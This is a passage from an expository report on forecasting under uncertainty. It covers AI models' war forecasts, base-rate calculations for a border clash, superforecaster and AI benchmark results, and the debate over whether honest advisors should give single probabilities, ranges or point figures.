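The written answers fit this pattern. The models traced economic consequences well, noting for example that insurers could close a shipping route by withdrawing cover even if no ship sank. They were less reliable about what governments would do. Just before the war, all of them recognised that American strikes might be imminent. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave much more weight to the talks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when asked next whether the United States might prefer sanctions or diplomacy. The average was lowest, at 0.55, after nine countries had become involved, when every model thought further expansion likely.

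These scores are weak evidence about forecasting skill. The formula is not a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.58 by saying so and 0.70 by claiming certainty. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the scores, and they present the numbers as secondary to the models' written reasoning. The economic questions may also have been easier, since almost anyone would expect gas prices to rise when a major exporter stops producing. Without a baseline forecast for each theme, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from better reasoning.

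The models' forecasts of how the war would end changed quickly. Before the strikes, all of them predicted a fairly quick and clean resolution, and GPT-5.4 rated a narrow nuclear deal through Oman most likely. Early in the fighting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted a ceasefire framework within 2 to 8 weeks. By 6 March, it predicted a formal one in 6 to 12 weeks, while GPT-5.4 predicted a long frozen conflict after a first pause.

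Some lengthening of the estimates is reasonable, because each day without a ceasefire rules out the shortest wars. But a forecaster who has to revise a range this much within about a week probably made the first one too narrow. The study ended before the war did, so it can't show whether the later estimates were right. Newer models have replaced the ones it tested, but they also lack information about leaders' intentions.

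### Working out the border clash

An assistant can still give the person with family near the border a reasoned probability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 4% of comparable clashes became wars within three months. Suppose also that one government has now called up its reserves, and that such call-ups are five times as common before wars as before clashes that fade away.

Imagine 1,000 such clashes:

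1. Forty become wars and 960 don't.
2. The sign appears before half of the wars, which is 20 cases.
3. It appears in a tenth of the other clashes, which is 96 cases.
4. The sign therefore appears 116 times, and 20 of those cases become wars. The chance of war is 20/116, or about 17%.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24. Multiplying by five gives 5 to 24, which is a probability of 5/29, or 17%.

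War is still unlikely after a sign that is "five times as common before wars," though someone who hears that phrase may conclude otherwise. Peaceful endings are so much more common that most of the alarms are false. But the chance of war has more than quadrupled, to about one in six, and saying "there will be no war" would hide that risk.

A second sign, such as the evacuation of an embassy, should raise the estimate only to the extent that it adds new information. If it were also five times as common before wars and independent of the call-up, the chance would rise to 51%. If the embassy left only because of the call-up, the chance would stay at 17%. Warning signs often share a cause, so multiplying them as if they were independent can easily make war look nearly certain when the situation is only worrying.

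The choice of comparison class can matter as much as the news. The table shows the answer for three possible classes, again with invented base rates:

| Comparison class | Share that became wars | Chance after the warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| All threats and displays of force | 1% | 5% |
| Exchanges of fire | 4% | 17% |
| Exchanges of fire between neighbours who have fought before | 10% | 36% |

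The narrowest reference class looks the most relevant, but its base rate is the least certain. If it contained 25 clashes and one became a war, the observed rate would be 4%, with a usual 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 20%. A broader class with 40 wars in 1,000 clashes would have the same rate, but an interval of only about 3% to 5%. The broader class gives a more precise rate but includes conflicts less similar to the one in question, so it is sensible to try several classes and see how much their rates differ.

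The assistant should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If it limits the comparison to clashes in which a government called up reserves, the base rate already includes that warning sign, so it should not multiply by five. The factor of five is uncertain too. A factor of two would lower the 17% to 8%, and a factor of ten would raise it to 29%.

The answer also depends on how escalation is defined. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection* (2026) tested forecasts for five countries with ongoing conflicts and counted an escalation whenever deaths over the next 14 days exceeded 130% of the two-week baseline, which happened in 21% of its 310 test cases. If ten people died in the baseline period, 14 deaths in the next two weeks would count. An assistant that used this 21% as the chance of a border clash becoming a war would be using the rate of a much more common event.

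### Can a forecast of war raise tension?

A forecast can change the course of a crisis, as it can move a stock price. If a widely trusted assistant says that war is likely, one government may call up troops as a precaution, and the other may take this as preparation for an attack. Families leaving the border area could have a similar effect. A forecast can also reduce the danger by prompting mediators to act, which is one reason governments and aid agencies want early warnings.

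A simple model shows how much reactions to a published forecast could change the chance of war. Suppose the chance is 10% if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds 0.4 points. A forecaster who publishes 10% then makes the true chance 14%. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is about 17%, the solution to p = 10% + 0.4p. If each point instead lowered the chance by 0.4 points, because mediators responded, the correct forecast would be about 7%.

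Nobody knows how much forecasts affect crises, or even whether a forecast makes escalation more or less likely in a particular crisis, because no one can observe the same crisis without the forecast. A private answer to one worried relative will hardly influence two governments, but the same answer might influence them if it is given to millions of people, including officials on both sides.

Reactions to forecasts also make the forecasts harder to judge. If a warning leads to talks that prevent a war, the warning will be scored as a false alarm. Scoring many forecasts together doesn't remove this problem, because the most influential warnings could look the least accurate afterwards.

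## How far forecasting skill reaches in human affairs

Wars are so rare that a forecaster's record on them is usually too short to judge. Researchers therefore run tournaments in which people answer hundreds of questions about elections, economies and conflicts, and score all the answers together. In these tournaments, some people have forecast human affairs better than simple baselines, mostly over periods of up to a year. Developers of AI forecasters now measure their systems against those people.

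### What tournaments have shown about people

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political and economic experts, and his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the results for 284 experts. Most questions had three possible answers, such as a quantity rising, falling or staying about the same, so someone who knew nothing could give each answer a probability of one third. As a group, the experts did only slightly better than such equal guesses would, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. They were also overconfident. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they called certain didn't happen.

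From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a much larger tournament. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. Its thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions. The project called its best 2% each year "superforecasters". About 70% of them kept that rank the following year, compared with the 2% or so expected by luck. Some of this consistency arose because the project put superforecasters together in teams. In the project's randomised experiments, teamwork and a short training in probability each improved accuracy.

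Skill let these forecasters predict further ahead, but only up to a limit. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary volunteers looking 100 days ahead. In Tetlock's earlier study, experts' accuracy had declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

Some things change slowly enough to be predictable further ahead. A 2023 study by Tetlock and colleagues examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster on topics where specialists had no advantage.

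Success on such questions can easily look like foresight. If a border has a 1% chance of changing each year, it has about a 5% chance of changing within 5 years and about a 22% chance within 25. Someone who always says "no change" will be right about 95% of the time over 5 years and 78% over 25, without knowing anything about the countries. So the comparison between specialists and generalists matters more than the raw accuracy of either.

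Subject knowledge doesn't always help, even over a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and experts on threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Large crowds make well-calibrated forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, with lead times from hours to years. Events happened about as often as the crowds' probabilities implied, though the crowds were biased in some highly consequential areas. Good overall calibration doesn't establish skill at the longest lead times.

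The border clash question has a three-month horizon, well within the range where good forecasters have shown skill on average. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting particular crises ten years ahead.

### Limits that more data did not remove

The forecasters in these tournaments may have been limited only by a lack of information. Two studies tested this possibility by giving researchers far more data than political forecasters get.

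In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as school grades, material hardship and eviction for American children and their families when the child was 15. The teams had almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected from the child's birth to age 9. They trained their models on the age-15 results for about half the families and predicted the results for the rest.

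The organisers scored each model by the fraction of squared error it removed compared with predicting the average for everyone, a type of skill score also used for weather forecasts. The best models scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 leaves the typical error at 89% of its original size (√0.8), and a score of 0.05 leaves it at 97%. A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best entries. The models tended to fail on the same families, so a cleverer method would probably not have helped much.

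The Challenge is better evidence about the effect of adding more variables than about the effect of adding more families, because a few thousand cases may be too few to reveal complicated patterns. A study of millions of people might do better. But Ian Lundberg and colleagues, who interviewed 40 of the families for a 2024 paper, concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to stay unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

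In 2016, Travis Martin and colleagues tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter. They had an enormous number of posts, with details of their content, their authors and how the authors' earlier posts had done. Even with all this data, their best model explained less than half of the variation in spread.

To find out whether better data would allow accurate prediction, Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading through an artificial network that they knew completely. Predictions could be very good if all posts were equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing. Slight differences between posts, or small errors in judging their appeal, substantially reduced the best accuracy possible. They concluded that the realistic limit was not far from what their model had already achieved, and that other social systems, where data are harder to get, are probably even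 less predictable. The exchange of attacks in a border clash is a chain reaction, like the sharing of posts.

That is evidence that much of the uncertainty is irreducible. The best human forecasters may therefore be closer to the limit than their error rates suggest, and a more capable AI may have less room for improvement in forecasting than in mathematics.

### AI against the best human forecasters

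ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. It releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices, temperatures and conflict events. The other half are "market questions", taken from sites where people bet on or predict future events. On a betting site, a contract might pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents roughly means that traders think the event has a 36% chance.

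The benchmark converts the Brier score into an index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score))

A perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always says 50% scores 50. The Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty because people and AI systems have answered different questions.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters' on ForecastBench. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the same for several systems, including ones from xAI, Google DeepMind and Cassi AI. Cassi AI's system was also the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute's earlier article, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had extrapolated that overall parity would arrive in November 2026, so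 progress was slightly faster than the trend.

"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". Cassi's p-value was 0.41, so if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large would appear by chance 41% of the time. That gives no reason to think they differ, but a test with few questions can easily miss a real difference. The superforecasters answered only one set of questions, in July 2024, and just 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The Institute warned that its comparison with them grows less reliable over time.

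Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, objected within days. Its response, *Not So Fast*, complains that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs. It also points out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the project's own experiments support its point about teamwork.

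In a survey of superforecasters published in February 2026, the median forecast was that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028. Some who expected AI to win were not impressed by the prospect. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who noted that if enough AI systems took the test, one would eventually pass by chance.

The forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving professionals and AI systems the same new questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The difference was nowhere near significant (p = 0.935). The bot team's results since 2024 show how much of the gap has closed:

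| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals (0 = equal) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Metaculus bases scores of this type on 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between two forecasters' probabilities. If the bots gave 60% to something that happened, a gap of 0.26 points means the professionals gave it 60.2%, and a gap of 20 points, as in 2025, means they gave it 73%.

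The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots for a team also matters, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. An ordinary user's assistant may be closer to the average bot than to the top ten.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions each season. In August 2026 they held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) thinks they are close. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares the Cup to an exhibition match and attributes the bots' success largely to research. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic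 from Ethiopian government files.

The Institute promised a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, but the July result was still the current one when *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reviewed the field on 19 November. Alexander concludes that AI now equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. The Metaculus result is better evidence that AI equals top humans than that it beats them, at least for the best AI systems and for questions that resolve within a few months.

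### Accuracy and added information

A forecaster can match the superforecasters without knowing anything the public doesn't. Suppose a contract trades at 95 cents and an assistant reports a 95% chance. If the market is calibrated, the assistant's expected Brier score is 0.0475, which looks excellent, but anyone could have got the same score by copying the price.

Market questions on ForecastBench come with a market price. The Institute earlier found that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices the model had seen, which Good Judgment cites as a sign of copying. But the superforecasters also had prices, and one wrote that the current 36% seemed about right.

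In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined how much forecasters improved on the market price. For each entry with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus subtracted the market's Brier score from the forecaster's and tested whether the difference could be due to chance. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of 527 forecasters would look good by luck alone.

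The price clearly accounts for much of the score. The benchmark's organisers run their own basic models with and without it. The models' median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored about 70.9.

Two entries came close to beating the market. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 lower than the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 lower (0.0830 against 0.1003), which gives the superforecasters a skill of about 0.17 relative to the market. Dominus gives both results extra weight because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is sound for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but weaker for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had scored well on the same leaderboard.

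Forecasters saw a price from ten days before their forecasts were due, but the score compares them with the price on the due date. This made the test harder, because the later price was more accurate, with a Brier score about 0.008 lower. Some of the 442 may therefore have improved on the price they saw. On the published leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored above the level Dominus calculated for repeating the older price, although luck may explain some of those.

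*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the most advanced general models added almost no information beyond the market price, and larger models did no better. Superforecasters added far more, but only one round of their forecasts was available.

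A more recent result from human forecasters supports the same conclusion. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the superforecasters' forecasts with the odds on Polymarket, a betting exchange, on the day before the US midterm elections. Across 16 races, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101 (lower is better). Alaska was still uncalled, but the superforecasters led whoever won there. Iowa accounts for about 0.006 of the 0.015 gap, since the superforecasters gave the winning Democrat a 52% chance and the market gave him 43%. They were also more confident than the market about the Democrats who won Ohio and Michigan. Elections held on the same day tend to swing together, so this is much weaker evidence than 16 independent successes would be.

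### A system that beat the crowd

The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, reports an AI system that did improve on the crowd's price. (Allan Murphy, who took the Brier score apart, is a different person.) The system works as follows:

1. It starts with a probability of 50% and reads the question, including the market price if there is one.
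2. It chooses one action, such as a web search.
3. It writes down a new probability, the main evidence on each side and what it still needs to find out.
4. It repeats this up to ten times, then submits a probability.
5. It does all of this five times, averages the answers on the log-odds scale, and adjusts them for past miscalibration.

On 200 market questions from October and November 2025, the system had an index of 85.2, against 81.5 for the market price alone, a highly significant difference. The corresponding Brier scores are about 0.022 and 0.034, which gives the system a skill of 0.36 relative to the market. Four other leading systems, including an earlier version of Cassi's, had scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the price's.

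The system needed the price to do this. Without it, the index was only 77.1, so the system's own research was less accurate than the crowd but contained information the crowd had missed.

Part of the advantage of Murphy's system may have come from fresher information. The system could search for news up to the forecast date, while the market price in the comparison appears to be the one supplied with each question, which was about ten days old. In Dominus's larger sample, the market's Brier score improved by 0.008 over ten days, and Murphy's system beat the market price by 0.012. Subtracting one figure from the other would be unreliable because the samples differ, but a comparison with the newer price would be more convincing.

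Murphy also ran the test after the events had happened. Filters removed web pages from after the forecast date, and an audit found that only 1.5% of the search results the system saw were from after that date. The result is good evidence that research by an AI can add information to a market price, but a live test still has to confirm it.

Trading profit is another test of forecasting skill, because a forecaster who only matches the market price can't make one. Murphy cites Prediction Arena, an experiment in which six advanced models traded with real money. Most lost money, with losses of 16% to 31% on the exchange Kalshi. Preseen's founder claims a huge profit on the same exchange, so a specialised system may find mispriced contracts where general models don't.

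### Scores by type of question

Murphy's overall index was 73.8, but it varied enormously with the source of the questions:

| Questions | Index | What explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Will a share price be higher? | 49.6 | Prices already reflect what traders know |
| Will an economic indicator rise? | 53.2 | Some indicators follow trends, but many move almost randomly |
| Will a French weather station be warmer on a later date? | 60.8 | The seasons are predictable, but the daily weather is not |
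| Will a fact on Wikipedia change? | 83.0 | Most answers are nearly certain in advance |
| Questions from the betting site Manifold | 90.7 | Most events didn't happen, and the system saw the crowd's estimate |

Every method Murphy compared did no better than chance on share prices. On the temperature questions, a count of past temperatures at the same time of year scored 59.1 alone, while Cassi's system scored 51.0. Murphy therefore used the historical record without the language model. An assistant should similarly rely on the historical record when asked about the weather for a wedding six weeks away.

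All the methods did quite well on armed conflict, but this is weak evidence that they could help the person with family near the border, because a forecaster could do well without knowing anything about a particular conflict. Half of the questions were about whether a country would have more than ten times its usual level of violence, which never happened. The other half were about whether violence would increase at all, which happened about 22% of the time. A forecaster who knew only these two rates would have a Brier score of 0 on the first half and 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17, on the second. The average is 0.086, for an index of about 71, which is far above 50.

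The mix of questions can therefore raise a score by itself. Suppose an assistant says 50% for every share price and 0% for every tenfold jump in violence. If a test has equal numbers of both, its Brier score is 0.125 and its index is 65. If four in five questions are about violence, its index rises to 78, although its forecasts are the same. In Murphy's experiments, differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores and differences between methods for less than 3%.

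A user also can't assume that a model good at one topic will stay good at it after an upgrade. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 Polymarket questions without web access. On the more recent questions, Anthropic's four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, against 0.216 for always forecasting the overall frequency, so their skill was only 0.11 to 0.15. Geopolitics was the best topic for Claude Opus 4.1 and the worst for its successor, Opus 4.6. Their overall scores were close (0.183 and 0.192), so those scores were a poor guide to performance on geopolitics. The geopolitics comparison rests on just 34 questions, and newer models with web access should do better.

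Some kinds of question remain largely untested. Alexander reports that AI systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash, and that a new test is under way. People and AI have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Alexander's example is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year.

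An assistant's overall forecasting score is therefore weak evidence of its skill on a particular question. The same system could help someone judge an election, add nothing to the historical weather record for a wedding date, and do no better than a coin toss at predicting whether a share price will rise or fall. If the investor asks how far to trust its forecast, the assistant should describe how well such systems predict share prices over about 90 days compared with the baseline, even if its rank against superforecasters sounds more impressive.

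## Whether an honest advisor should give a number

AI systems do no better than a coin toss at predicting whether a share price will rise. One could conclude that an honest assistant should give the investor no number at all. The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can predict the outcome with skill.
2. Someone who states a number implies that they can.
3. It is misleading to imply skill that one lacks.

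If all three are true, an honest advisor should decline to give a number.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of some numbers but not others, even within one question. Nobody can reliably say whether the index will rise over 90 days, but recent volatility helps predict how far it might move. The couple's wedding date is beyond the range of weather forecasts. The border clash is harder to classify, because good forecasters have shown skill on three-month political questions in general, but not on the timing of particular wars.

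The second premise is plausible. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that listeners infer more than a speaker literally says, because they assume the speaker has evidence and is trying to be helpful. If an assistant says "the index will be at 5,200", the investor will assume it has some reason to prefer 5,200 to 5,100. But Grice pointed out that a speaker can cancel such an implication by adding a few words. An assistant that says "It rains there on three such dates in ten, and nobody can say more than that yet" gives a number and disclaims any skill beyond it. The premise therefore fails when the assistant labels the number as a baseline forecast.

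The label has to be accurate. For the wedding, it refers to a weather record that anyone can look up. For the border clash, the invented figures gave a 5%, 17% or 36% chance of war depending on the comparison class, so calling any one of them "the baseline" would hide the choice of class. Too many digits can also make a labeled number misleading, since "17.2%" suggests more precision than any record of past clashes can support.

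The third premise is true, but it applies to refusals too. If the assistant has a figure but replies only that it can't predict the weather, the couple may reasonably conclude that it knows nothing relevant, in which case the omission has misled them.

The argument is therefore a good reason not to give unlabelled numbers, but it doesn't show that an honest advisor should give no numbers at all. People who accept this still disagree about which numbers are worth giving.

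### The case for always stating a probability

People have to act whether or not anyone gives them a forecast. Suppose a couple can hire a marquee for $1,000, and rain without one would cost them $5,000 in spoiled food and equipment. Hiring it pays on average if the chance of rain is above 20%, because 20% of $5,000 is $1,000. If they don't hire it, they are acting as if the chance were below 20%, even if they have never thought about it. If the baseline chance of rain is 30%, they should hire it.

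Bayesian decision theory generalises this. Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they assign a single probability to each event and maximise their expected benefit. An older argument, by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, shows that someone with inconsistent probabilities can accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose a gambler thinks that rain and dry weather each have a 60% chance, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it stays dry. The gambler spends $1.20 on the two tickets and gets $1 back whatever the weather.

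Philip Tetlock, who ran the forecasting tournaments, adds the practical reason that probabilities can be scored. An advisor who says only that the clash "could" become a war can't be wrong, so nobody, including the advisor, can learn from the advisor's record. Small differences between probabilities also carry information, at least on questions where forecasters have skill. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman, Tetlock and colleagues found that rounding hundreds of thousands of tournament forecasts into a few broad categories made them less accurate, and that the best forecasters lost the most accuracy.

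The main objection to giving a single probability is that it doesn't show how much evidence supports it. An estimate that 4% of clashes become wars could come from a record of 25 clashes or 1,000. If the next clash becomes a war, the rate rises to 7.7% with the short record but only to 4.1% with the long one.

A Bayesian can reply that the difference matters less than it seems for a decision that has to be made today, because both figures imply the same expected loss. The difference matters a great deal to someone who can wait for more evidence, and the advisor can say how much evidence there is. This is a reasonable reply, but a Bayesian who gives it concedes that the probability alone was an incomplete answer.

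*Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, concludes that the only theoretically sound way to get an event's probability from a language model is to have the model state it as part of its answer. The model also assigns a probability to each possible next word, but the paper argues that these aren't reliable forecasts, because predicting a good response is a different task from estimating how likely an event is. For instance, suppose the chance of rain is 30% and training rewards whichever reply is more often right. When asked whether it will rain, the model should then always answer "no", and its probability for that word could approach 100%, although the chance of a dry day is only 70%.

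### The case against

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. People can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the shape of the die, and an insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting fires among many similar houses. Knight thought that neither method usually works for important business decisions, because each situation is too unusual for anyone to find enough similar cases to count. Economists now call this Knightian uncertainty.

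In these terms, rain on the wedding date is a risk, and so are ordinary movements in the index. The border clash is much closer to uncertainty. Knight thought people could still judge how likely they are to be right under uncertainty, and noted that business owners do. But such a judgement doesn't have the same basis as an insurer's figures, and a percentage can make the two look alike.

John Kay and Mervyn King develop this view in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that people often can't list everything that might happen, let alone attach probabilities to it, and do better to ask what is going on and choose plans that can survive surprises. One of their examples is the 2011 decision to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been living. Barack Obama's advisers gave him probabilities ranging from about 40% or lower to 95%. Obama treated the odds as about even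 and later complained that the probabilities had disguised the uncertainty, and Kay and King agree with him.

Tetlock and Dan Gardner draw almost the opposite lesson from the same meeting. Most of the estimates were above 50%, so a combined estimate would have been too, and "about even" discarded some of the information. Both readings leave out how the number would affect Obama's decision. The disagreement among the advisers made no difference if he would have ordered the raid at either 50% or 80%, but it was crucial if he needed at least 60%.

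Results from forecasting tournaments are the best evidence against a strict Knightian view. Tournament forecasters also answered questions about particular elections, treaties and conflicts, and some were well calibrated and beat simple baselines. A forecaster can therefore give a useful probability for a unique event. Kay and King's defenders can answer that tournament organisers choose questions with clear definitions, short deadlines and a known list of outcomes. That does limit the evidence, but it doesn't justify refusing the border question, which has a three-month deadline and could have a clear definition of war.

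### Choosing a plan without settling the probability

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation proposed an alternative in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), now known as robust decision making. Instead of predicting the future and then choosing the best plan for it, an analyst looks for a plan that works acceptably across many futures:

1. List the available plans, the goals and the main uncertainties.
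2. Calculate how each plan would do in a large number of possible futures.
3. For each future, measure each plan's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future.
4. Choose a plan whose regret is usually small, find the futures in which it does badly, and try to improve it.
5. Work out how likely those bad futures would have to be before another plan became preferable.

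The person with family near the border could do a small version of this. The losses below are invented and combine money, disruption and danger.

| Plan for the family | Cost if there is no war | Cost if there is a war | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as normal | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Prepare to leave at short notice | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| Leave now | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Preparing is never the best plan in hindsight, but it has the smallest maximum regret. If the chance of war is p, the average loss is 3 + 27p for preparing, 100p for carrying on and 20 for leaving. Preparing therefore has the lowest average loss when p is between about 4% and 63%.

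The three comparison classes gave 5%, 17% and 36%, which all fall inside that interval. Whichever class is right, the family should pack documents, fill the car and arrange somewhere to stay. An assistant would help them more by explaining this than by giving any of the three percentages.

A critic can object that the method relies on probabilities without stating them. Someone has to decide which futures to include, and leaving one out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. But if they include every conceivable future and choose a plan only for its maximum regret, a disaster that almost certainly won't happen could determine the choice. Lempert and colleagues can accept much of this, since their method does use probabilities, but only late, to check whether a plausible change in them would change the plan. The family still needs to know that the chance of war is more likely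 to be 17% than 0.1%, so the assistant has to give at least a rough number.

### Giving a range of probabilities

A middle view is that the assistant should give a range of probabilities, such as "somewhere between 5% and 36%". Philosophers and statisticians call this an imprecise probability. It differs from a range of outcomes, such as 92 to 112 for the index. Defenders of imprecise probabilities think they are more honest than a single figure when the evidence doesn't favour one.

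In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described two choices that show the appeal of this view. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. For the same prize, many people would rather bet on drawing red than black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability of drawing black explains both choices, because the first implies that it is below one third and the second implies that it is above one third. But the choices make sense if people think that the probability could be anywhere from zero to two thirds, and prefer bets whose odds they know.

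Adam Elga raised a well-known objection in 2010. Consider two bets on whether the clash becomes a war:

| | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Bet A is worth taking on average if the chance of war is below 60%, and bet B if it is above 40%. Anyone who gives war a single probability will therefore accept at least one of them. But someone who thinks the chance lies between 10% and 80% could find reason to refuse A and then B, even though taking both would have earned $5 for certain.

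Defenders of ranges can reply that a sensible person who knows both bets are coming would consider them together. This reply works when people can plan ahead, but they often can't. The problem is also smaller for an advisor than for a gambler, because the advisor doesn't place the bet. The family can combine the assistant's range with their own judgment of how much danger to accept.

The ends of the range may also be no better founded than a single number. The assistant can justify an endpoint of 5% rather than 3% only if the ends come from something it can name, such as the broadest and narrowest reasonable comparison classes. A range that it widened just to be safe conveys very little information.

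Ranges are also hard to score. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 2012 that no scoring rule that produces a single number can be strictly proper for imprecise probabilities, so a forecaster scored this way won't always have a reason to report the exact range it believes. A practical compromise is to give a central probability and a range around it, such as "about 17%, but between 5% and 36% depending on which past clashes you compare it with." The central figure can be scored, and the range shows how fragile that figure is.

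### When someone needs one figure

Some requests for a point forecast are reasonable. A budget needs a single figure for next year's exchange rate, and a relief charity has to order a specific number of tents. If the advisor declines to give a number, somebody else will choose one, probably with less thought.

The charity still needs to say what the figure is for. In the 2011 version of *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting argues that anyone who asks for a point forecast should either tell the forecaster in advance how errors will count or ask for a specific feature of the distribution, such as its mean or median. Suppose the charity, which works near the disputed border, expects the following demand for tents next month:

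| Families needing a tent | Chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 600 | 5% |

The most likely demand is 0. The median is 20, meaning that demand has at least a 50% chance of being 20 or lower and at least a 50% chance of being 20 or higher. The mean is 60, half of which comes from the 5% chance of a mass flight. Any of these could be the right figure, depending on who needs it.

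The best order depends on the costs of ordering too many and too few. Let each missing tent cost a and each unused one cost b. Ordering one more saves a if demand turns out to be higher than the order, and wastes b if it doesn't. The charity should keep adding tents until the two balance:

a × P(demand is higher) = b × P(demand is not higher)

P(demand is not higher) = a / (a + b)

If the two costs are equal, this gives 50%, which is the median. If a family without a tent is nine times as bad as an unused tent, it gives 90%, so the charity should order enough to cover demand nine times out of ten. That is 100 tents, since 50 would cover only 80% of cases. The average costs confirm it:

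| Tents ordered | Average cost if both errors cost 1 | Average cost if a missing tent costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 540 |
| 20 | 54 | 430 |
| 60 | 66 | 330 |
| 100 | 90 | 290 |

The mean, 60, is the right figure for a donor who pays for tents as families arrive and wants to set aside enough money for many such months. It isn't the best order in either column.

The same reasoning applies to the investor. The 90-day distribution centres on 102, which is a sensible figure for a spreadsheet if errors in either direction matter equally. If the investor needs the money for a house deposit and a shortfall would be nine times as bad as an equal surplus, they should plan on the 10th percentile, about 92. When a user wants one number, an assistant should therefore ask what it is for or say which feature of the distribution it is giving.

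Someone may copy the figure into a report and drop the explanation. The assistant can't prevent this, but "a planning figure of 92, with a one-in-ten chance of ending lower" is harder to mistake for a prediction than "92".

### What regulators have decided

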